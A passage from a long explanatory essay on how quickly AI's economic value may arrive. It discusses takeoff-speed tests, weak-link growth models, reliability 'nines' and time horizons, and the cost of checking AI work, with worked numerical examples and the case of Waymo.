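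The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2). If *g* is 2 or less, total output never doubles within a year. Four years before the doubling begins, AI output was *a*/*g*⁴, so takeoff is slow by the doubling test if

(1 + *a*) / (1 + *a*/*g*⁴) ≥ 2.

Substituting 1/(*g* − 2) for *a* reduces this to *g*⁴(3 − *g*) ≥ 2, which holds for *g* between 2 and about 2.97.

| Yearly multiplication of AI output (*g*) | AI output when the doubling begins | Total output at that point | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Result |
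|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 185% | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 98% | Just fast |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% | Fast |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 12.5% | Fast |

If AI output grows tenfold each year, it equals about 0.1% of human output two years before the doubling begins, just over 1% one year before, and 12.5% at the start. A year later it exceeds human output. Total output grows by roughly 0.1%, 1%, 11% and 100% in the four years ending with the doubling, so there is about one year of clear warning even though nothing in the model jumps. If human output also grows by 3% a year, the boundary rises to about 3.2, which is why AI output that triples every year passes the test in the earlier example.

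In a reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano agreed that the question was roughly whether AI output grows more or less than threefold a year, and he thought it was growing faster than that at the time. He raised his odds of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but almost all of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, where total output nearly doubles before the fastest growth begins. He put the probability of more abrupt scenarios below 10%.

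He also gave reasons why growth could slow or speed up. Investment cannot keep rising at its early pace once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and even with more AI workers, progress would still require more computers and more large training runs. When he wrote, running another copy of an AI added little to output, but he expected another copy to eventually be worth at least as much as another worker. Growth in AI's economic value could then speed up even if the supply of computing power grew at a constant rate.

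The date of powerful AI matters too. If the first one-year doubling of world output begins at the end of 2030, a slow takeoff requires output to double from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, because no earlier four-year doubling has occurred. That takes growth of about 19% a year, starting immediately. Anyone who expects powerful AI that soon but doesn't expect such growth has to expect a fast takeoff. In the same reply, Christiano suggested that people find a slow takeoff hard to picture mainly when they can't imagine transformative AI arriving as late as the 2030s, which he thought was the most likely decade.

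### What AI adds to human work

The additive model includes only what people and AI would each produce alone. Christiano's main objection is that people and AI complement each other, since AI can help people produce more before it can replace them.

Modest help from AI assistants can turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. Suppose the assistants raise people's own output during the four years before the one-year doubling begins, and the gain then levels off. If AI's separate output grows fourfold a year, a 34% gain in human output is enough to make takeoff slow. At tenfold growth, the gain has to be 78%. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of complementarity, the difference in the length of tasks that AI and people can handle, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow.

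Another participant in the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast* thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a job. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *p*) times its earlier level. Automating half the work can at most double output. Automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold, and 99% at most a hundredfold, so most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few per cent.

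Amdahl's law limits the early gains, but it doesn't make them negligible. By the same formula, a 34% rise in human output requires AI to take over about a quarter of people's work, and a 78% rise requires about 44%. But these are shares of all work in the economy. Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* points out that robotics has lagged behind AI for cognitive tasks, so AI may automate much knowledge work before it can do physical jobs. If half of all work were remote, AI would have to take over half of the remote work within four years to take over a quarter of all work. The participant who cited Amdahl's law said that changing their mind on this point would make a slow takeoff seem likely.

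Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what happens when people leave a process altogether. Christiano expects people to be contributing only modestly by then, so their departure would change little. Yudkowsky replied in their exchange that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how computers came to play Go without people.

Anthropic's experience with its own AI suggests that people can still be a serious bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents waiting for human input caused 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude. If delays take up half of a session, removing the waits for human input would make the work about 67% faster, but if they take up a tenth, the gain is about 9%. Both estimates assume that the AI can do without the corrections and decisions it was waiting for.

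## The case that value spreads over decades

In Anthropic's sessions with Claude, work often stopped while an agent waited for a person. Many growth economists think the whole economy has the same problem. AI may improve very fast at some tasks, but total output also depends on the tasks people still do, and people improve slowly. On this view, much of AI's value takes decades to arrive, however capable AI becomes.

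### Weak links

A phone company has to design a phone, obtain the chips, assemble the parts, ship the product and advertise it, and a failure at any step destroys much of the value of the others. Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from his own profession. An economist's desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, and the economist still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. (Charles Jones wrote this as a Stanford professor. He went on leave to work for Anthropic at the end of June 2026.)

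Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea into a model of growth. In its simplest form, total output *Y* combines the outputs of all the tasks, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes the exponent inside the brackets negative. A task with infinite output then adds zero to the sum, and the terms for the other tasks don't change, so total output remains finite.

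If σ is one half and there are only two tasks, the formula becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂. When each task produces 2 units, total output is 1. Increasing the first task's output tenfold raises the total to 1.82, and even an infinite increase raises it only to 2, the output of the second task.

The case for an elasticity (σ) below one rests partly on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Most of these find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit on σ. They also cite business spending on computers. When σ is below one, a task that becomes much cheaper should take a smaller share of income, because people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. The share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power had grown enormously.

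### Little at first, most at the end

Suppose AI could do some tasks infinitely well while the output of every other task stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of today's output and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, total output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its current level. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinite software would raise total output by about 2%.

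This formula matches Amdahl's law only because the elasticity, σ, is one half. In general, Jones and Tonetti raise 1/(1 − *s*) to the power σ/(1 − σ), so a lower elasticity makes the gains much smaller.

| Share of today's output that AI perfects | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
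| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times | 3.2 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a baseline σ of 0.3. At that value, perfecting all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise output by less than a fifth. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports a similar calculation in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and replacing it raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

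At every elasticity, most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. The model therefore supports both the view that AI will add little in the next few years and the view that gains will surge late.

Suppose AI perfects another tenth of today's economy each year. At an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by 11% in the first year, 25% in the sixth and 100% in the ninth. The doubling test counts this takeoff as slow, because output triples in the four years before the one-year doubling begins. At an elasticity of 0.3, output grows by less than 5% in the first year. It still doubles within a year near the end, but it rises by only about 85% in the four years before that doubling begins, so the takeoff narrowly counts as fast. If AI keeps the same pace, a lower elasticity, which makes weak links matter more, delays the value and makes its arrival more abrupt.

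These calculations assume that people whose tasks AI takes over stay idle. If labor were the only input and people could move freely between tasks, perfecting half of the economy would double the number of people working in the other half. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would then rise fourfold instead of twofold. The early gains would also be large enough to make the takeoff slow at either elasticity. The results therefore depend heavily on whether displaced workers can change occupations, such as from accountant to nurse or electrician, and on how long that takes.

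### What past automation did for growth

To put numbers on their model, Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. They had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, automating half of what remains takes about 40 years.

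In the model, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing on the day of the switch. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti put the gap in improvement rates at 3.6 percentage points a year or more in private business. Value therefore builds up gradually after a machine takes over a task, even though the takeover is sudden. This result requires the machine's cost to fall smoothly until it meets the worker's. If Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker arrived already able to do thousands of tasks far more cheaply than people, that condition would not hold, and firms would gain a lot at once.

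Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. The American private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra labour and capital explain) between 1950 and 2023. Better machines alone would have done little, because the tasks left to people would have held output back.

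The 87% is sensitive to the inputs and falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1. If automation was only half as fast as Deep Research estimated, the machines' measured advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They call this part of their method "heroic".

### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Society spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Firms then automate more tasks, and output rises, which pays for more research. Automation also makes research cheaper, because research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. But new ideas get harder to find. In the simulations, each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the yield of a given amount of research to a quarter.

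In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. American growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti ran this simulation three ways, assuming that machines eventually do every task, that people always keep 3% of tasks, or that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, even though growth eventually explodes in the first and falls to a low rate in the second.

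In the second simulation, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A real economy can't have infinite income, partly because AI can't create more land. The result means that the loop of ideas and automation has become strong enough to keep growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

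The simulated dates have changed a lot between versions. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February presentation in which full automation brought infinite income after about two centuries. In the March version, the simulation based on computers reached that point in less than four decades. In a May talk, Jones showed a newer run in which growth in the fast case reaches 13% in 2040. He regards the two simulations as extremes and expects something in between. Even if the start is slow, he thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

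Jones also warns that weak links delay AI's benefits but not its harms. Someone who wants to cause damage needs to break only one link, so an AI that was superhuman at programming could help a criminal attack the financial system long before AI could run an economy.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect a wait of decades, but they base this on how people adopt technology. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the spread of a technology into three stages, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning the model into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. In their account, most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, a few are innovations, and diffusion is far from complete.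 In slides with the same title, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

"Normal" refers to how a technology and a society change together. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique by oliviahelens, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that past technological revolutions guide their view, including the slow and uncertain way people adopted earlier inventions.

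Electricity is the usual precedent. Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and city life. Jones explains that a factory built for steam gained little from changing its power source alone. The gains came from placing small electric motors wherever they were needed, which required owners to reorganise production and sometimes move to a new site. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the United States Senate, quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

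Narayanan and Kapoor think the delay comes mainly after invention, so the abilities of the latest model are weak evidence for or against their view. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many people came round to that view because the model disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange and suggested that such readers might not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute it. Adoption is a better test, and the evidence so far is mixed. Personal agents reached many companies within weeks, much faster than electric motors did. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on American productivity growth still appears small.

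Either of the two arguments for a long wait could hold without the other. Even if firms adopted every useful system overnight, weak links would limit total output as long as people had to do the rest of the work. Slow adoption could also hold back growth for years, even if AI could do every task.

### Economists and AI forecasters

Economists and people who work on AI have argued about this for years without changing each other's minds much. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert 25%. The institute then shared each side's arguments with the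 other and rewarded people for predicting what the other side would say. The AI experts' median stayed at 25%, and the superforecasters' fell to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's case, but their forecasts did not converge.

Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments are too weak to move anyone far from where they started. In the growth models, for example, small changes in inputs lead to very different forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while fellow economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7. All three use the same formula, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out.

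Critics of Jones and Tonetti doubt that weak links will hold growth back for as long as the model implies. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest run. It attributes the model's slow growth almost entirely to its low elasticity, not to its rate of automation. But the elasticity matters much less once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour. Bayesian Investor expects that to happen soon, because general-purpose robots should match a typical human worker by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti name several jobs they expect people to keep for decades, such as rewiring an old building, teaching a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these jobs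 the economy needs in order to grow.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to how the model treats innovation. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, but real companies have strong reasons to work on the tasks that slow down everything else, and they spend more on removing a bottleneck as it becomes more valuable. The model also doesn't separately account for AI that improves AI, or for digital workers that companies can add much faster than the human population grows. Its settings come from decades when machines had to be designed for particular tasks, so they may be a poor guide to systems that learn many tasks at once. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a better model with them.

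Digital workers alone would not remove the weak links. A million AI programmers add little if software is already abundant, but much more if they can also design robots to do the remaining physical work. The historical record can't show how soon that will happen, because Jones and Tonetti measured automation in a period when nothing like these workers existed.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas answer the forecasters without assuming that AI will be weak. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and they show that a standard textbook model can turn it into explosive growth. They doubt that the real economy will meet five conditions, all of which they consider necessary:

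- AI automates work quickly in every part of the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces.
- Buyers can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second condition is also a reply to Bayesian Investor's claim that the jobs left to people won't matter for growth. GDP growth is roughly an average of growth in each kind of good, weighted by what people spend on it. If half of spending goes on care, housing and other things whose output hardly rises, the other half has to grow by 20% a year for the total to grow by 10%. As automated goods get cheaper, spending may shift towards goods that stay scarce, which gives the fast-growing part less weight. Robots that could build houses and care for the sick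 would weaken this reply, though some people would still want a human nurse, and good land would stay scarce.

The five conditions are also less independent than they look. If AI automated research, for instance, it would probably speed up the automation of everything else. A forecaster who multiplied the five separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance that all five conditions hold.

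Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how much richer people will be, because growth rates are hard to picture. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. They consider annual growth of 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which is more than twice America's long-run rate. They have also bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. They could win that bet even if growth were 10% a year, far above their baseline.

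## How a gain in reliability turns into value

Growth models such as Jones and Tonetti's treat each task as either automated or not. A firm deciding whether to give a task to AI also has to consider how often the AI will make mistakes, what a mistake costs, and what it costs to find one. Depending on these costs, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% may be worth very little or nearly the whole price of the task.

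### How errors compound

Most work consists of many steps, and a mistake in one step can spoil the result. If a task has *n* steps and an AI succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success at each step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

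Compounding can turn steady improvement into something close to a jump. If an AI's success rate at each step rises from 90% to 99%, it goes from almost never finishing a hundred-step task to finishing more than a third of the time.

The formula assumes that nobody repairs a mistake along the way. If a test after each step shows whether it worked, the AI can repeat only the steps that fail. At 90% success per step, a ten-step task then takes about 11 steps of work on average. An AI that discovers its mistakes only at the end and has to start again needs about 29. At 99%, the difference shrinks to about one step (10.1 against 11.1), so testing each step helps most while the AI is still unreliable.

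Long projects can be tested at many points. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one small fault, but a month of software work usually splits into pieces. If AI could consistently do 80-hour pieces, teams of agents might keep making progress on projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

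Other evidence suggests that *p*ⁿ is too optimistic, because a step can become harder when it is part of a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments with two open reasoning models, comparing each task with a version that had twice as many steps. Both versions began with the same steps, and accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. The longer version also gave the model longer lists to work through, which seemed to account for the largest part of the fall.

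### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Compounding also connects an AI's time horizon at 50% success with the much shorter horizon at which people could rely on it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for this. Suppose an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success. If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the AI completes a task of length *t* with probability

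(1/2)^(*t*/*T*₅₀).

Setting this equal to a required success rate *q* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at that rate:

*T*(*q*) = *T*₅₀ × ln(1/*q*) / ln 2.

An AI with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would therefore have a horizon of about 13 hours at 80%, 35 minutes at 99% and 3.5 minutes at 99.9%. It would have a 50% chance of finishing a week's work, but a firm that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred could give it only tasks of up to about half an hour.

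At these high success rates, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. The AI's 50% horizon must double about 3.3 times to make up for this. Ord used a doubling time of seven months, so each nine would take about two years. Horizons later grew faster. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026), the research organisation that introduced it, put the growth at about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, each nine would take about one year.

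METR also estimates horizons at 80% success, which makes it possible to test Ord's rule.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, Ord's rule | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | About 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Over 16 h | Over 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

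Ord tried the rule on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found it close enough, given the noise in the data, but it does worse on later models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that Opus 4.5 was no better than older models at 80% success, despite its record at 50%. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* includes results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which also falls well short of the rule. Even METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's rule predicts about three times shorter.

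Part of the gap comes from the way METR calculates horizons. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, and models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) recalculated the figures for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Ord's rule would then predict an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, which is still too high, but by less than 50%. A firm that delegates thousands of short tasks can't ignore the easy failures, though, because it will meet them every day.

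In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure per minute is highest at the start of a task and then falls. The new rule raises the fraction ln(1/*q*)/ln 2 to the power 1/*k*, where *k* is 1 if the risk is constant and less than 1 if it falls. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI agents cluster around 0.6.

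| Required success | Horizon with constant risk | Horizon with falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

The figures for 99% and above are extrapolations, and Ord calls them "deeply uncertain". METR's S-shaped curve fits the data about as well as the falling-risk curve, but gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 50% horizons have become hard to measure. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

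Results on METR's tasks may also overstate how well AI performs at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the comparison uses extrapolated benchmark results, it is stronger evidence about forecasts that extend METR's measurements than about the measurements themselves.

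### Failures that a user can predict

Zhao disputes the claim that risk falls during a task. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, METR's curve would have the same shape even if the risk within each task stayed constant or rose.

Repeated attempts suggest that a model's success rate varies a great deal from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, on tasks close to its 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding that a model's attempts at the same METR task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas about 60% would be expected if the attempts were independent.

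When an AI has a 50% success rate, whether it succeeds depends much more on the task than on chance. Someone who learns which tasks it always gets right can delegate those and do the rest themselves, and so get reliable work from a system with a poor average.

### What a firm saves by delegating

Suppose a task costs $100 to do by hand, and an AI run costs $2. If someone checks the AI's work and finds a failure, redoing the task costs $100. If nobody checks, a failure costs $1,000. For an AI with success rate *p* and a checking cost of *c* dollars, the firm's average saving is

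- 100*p* − 2 − *c* if it checks every result,
- 98 − 1,000(1 − *p*) if it checks nothing,
- 0 if it keeps doing the task by hand.

The firm chooses whichever is largest. The last column of the table shows the average savings for an office where half the tasks cost $20 to check and half cost $80.

| AI's success rate | Saving, $20 checks | Saving, $80 checks | Average saving, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
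| 50% | $28 | $0 | $14 |
| 90% | $68 | $8 | $38 |
| 99% | $88 | $88 | $88 |
| 99.9% | $97 | $97 | $97 |

With $20 checks, the AI is worth using once it succeeds more than 22% of the time, and each further percentage point saves another dollar. The firm stops checking at about 98%. With $80 checks, delegation saves nothing until the AI reaches 82%, and at 91% it saves only about $9. The firm then stops checking, and because each mistake costs $1,000, each further percentage point saves another $10. Nearly all the value arrives between 91% and 99%. The same improvement in the AI therefore adds value gradually when checks are cheap and in a jump when they are expensive.

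METR similarly expects that some real-world tasks, those where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, will need a success rate above 98% before they are worth automating.

More expensive mistakes postpone the jump. If an uncaught failure costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, using an unchecked AI that is 99.9% reliable is still slightly worse than doing the task by hand. The saving reaches $88 only when the AI is 99.99% reliable, which is two more nines than before.

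A careless check can also remove the early gains. Suppose the $20 check misses one failure in ten. A caught failure costs $100 in extra work and a missed one costs $1,000, so the average failure costs $190. At 90% success, the saving falls from $68 to $59. At 50%, the firm would lose $17 by delegating, so it does the task by hand.

A firm that can predict an AI's failures can get more value from it without waiting for a better model. An AI with GPT-5's pattern of results always succeeds at a third of the tasks, never succeeds at another third, and succeeds half the time at the rest. If checks cost $80 each and the firm can't tell the tasks apart, it saves nothing. If it knows which tasks the AI always gets right, it can delegate those unchecked and save $98 on each, or about $33 averaged over all tasks. It first has to pay for checks to identify those tasks.

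In an office with many kinds of task, the jumps in value on individual tasks can add up to a steady rise in total value. Under Ord's original rule, an AI with a 40-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. When the horizon doubles, it also reaches 99% on tasks of 35 to 70 minutes. If the office spends the same amount of working time on tasks in each range from one length to twice that length, every doubling of the AI's horizon frees about the same amount of labour.

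METR cautions that doubling an AI's time horizon does not double the amount of automation. The AI may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Total value could still jump if checking AI work became easy everywhere at once.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for self-driving cars, popularised the phrase "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has achieved only the first nine, and that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thought the team had got through perhaps two or three nines in his about five years at Tesla. He expected progress to be much the same in software, where a mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

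Even when each extra nine of reliability takes a developer the same amount of work, customers can gain much more from one nine than from the next. In the delegation example with $80 checks, going from 90% to 99% adds $80 per task, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds $9.

Karpathy's rule summarizes his experience, and it concerns the work each nine takes, not the time. A developer with more money or better tools may add a nine faster. However, Ord's formula implies that each nine takes the same number of doublings in horizon, so if horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, each nine will also take about the same time.

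### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars were impressive long before they were useful to a taxi company. Karpathy recalled a ride around 2014 in a car from the Google project that became Waymo, and the car drove perfectly. But a taxi company saves no labour if it still has to pay someone to sit behind the wheel. In terms of the delegation example, checking the car takes as much labour as driving it, so the company saves nothing at any success rate until it can remove the driver.

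Mistakes also have severe consequences. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, and a driverless car has to match that record. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

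Waymo did pass the threshold, and its service then spread city by city. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Waymo reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025, and more than 400,000 across six metropolitan areas in February 2026.

Waymo's growth to 400,000 rides a week is rapid, but that is under 0.2% of the trips Uber arranges worldwide. The value of each ride changed as soon as a car could drive without a human driver inside. Total value rose gradually because Waymo had to buy cars, build depots, map streets and get permission in each new place. People still help remotely when a car's software can't determine what to do, but one person can serve many cars.

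The long wait for value from self-driving cars is a good precedent for AI in other work where mistakes are dangerous and someone would have to watch constantly. Their gradual spread afterwards is a weaker precedent for office work, since a software company can add copies of an agent without building anything in each city. Partial automation, such as automatic braking and lane-keeping, was also useful without being reliable enough to replace the driver. It helped drivers for years by making cars safer, but it did not make taxis cheaper.

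### Checking as the scarce input

If the cost of checking AI's work determines when its value arrives, the economy's capacity to check may limit how much value AI produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base their account of AI's economic effects on this idea in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. AI can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check, and they expect the value people get from it to stay "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth".

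This would explain the order in which people adopted AI. The first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. By the same reasoning, long projects should bring value later, because they take longer both to do and to check.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to be tempted to use AI unchecked on work they cannot verify when other people bear part of the cost of its mistakes. Suppose an uncaught failure in the delegation example costs the firm $300 and its customers $700. At 90% success, using the AI unchecked saves the firm $68 per task on average and costs customers $70. Society loses $2 per task, but the firm's accounts show only its own gain.

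They also expect human checkers to become scarcer. Experts learn their judgement partly by doing routine work early in their careers, so firms that automate junior jobs reduce the number of people who can later supervise the machines.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people must do the checking. Programmers already use automatic tests that run in seconds, and one AI can check another's work. Suppose an AI reviewer costs $2 and catches nine failures in ten, without raising false alarms. At 90% success, delegation then saves $77, compared with $8 when a person does the checking for $80. Such a reviewer would turn the abrupt rise in value into an early one, even if the AI doing the work did not improve.

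Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification a "tempting shortcut", because the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the system it reviews. If the reviewer catches only half the failures, the saving at 90% falls from $77 to $41. Adding reviewers helps much less if they all miss the same mistakes. Two independent reviewers that each miss one failure in ten would together miss one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model might still miss one in ten. Shared blind spots are a serious problem for automated checking, though $41 is still far more than the firm would save with an $80 human check.

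Another objection is that a firm can stop checking results once it has checked enough to establish how reliable the AI is. Human checking is then part of the cost of introducing the system and doesn't limit its output. An AI that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean results are fairly good evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. At $80 each, those checks cost $24,000, or 24 cents per task if the firm then delegates 100,000 similar ones.

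But each extra nine makes this evidence ten times as expensive. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 results without an error, which would cost $240,000 at the same price. By the same calculation, self-driving cars would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death before their record alone showed that they were at least as safe as the average American driver. Waymo opened to the public after far fewer miles, and its safety studies rely on injuries and other crashes that happen more often than deaths.

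The evidence also applies only to the system and the kind of task the firm tested. A new version of the model may fail on different cases, and the 300 may not have included some rare types of case. If developers release new models every few months, a cautious firm may still be testing one version when the next goes on sale, and may keep paying people to check work that no longer needs checking.

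## Whether firms adopt AI in small steps or all at once

The delegation example values each task separately, but a job combines many tasks, and the gain from automating one can depend on who does the others. Economists have built several models of this in which AI improves smoothly. In some, firms hand work to AI a little at a time, while in others they change almost nothing for years and then reorganise all at once.

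### Jobs in which every task matters

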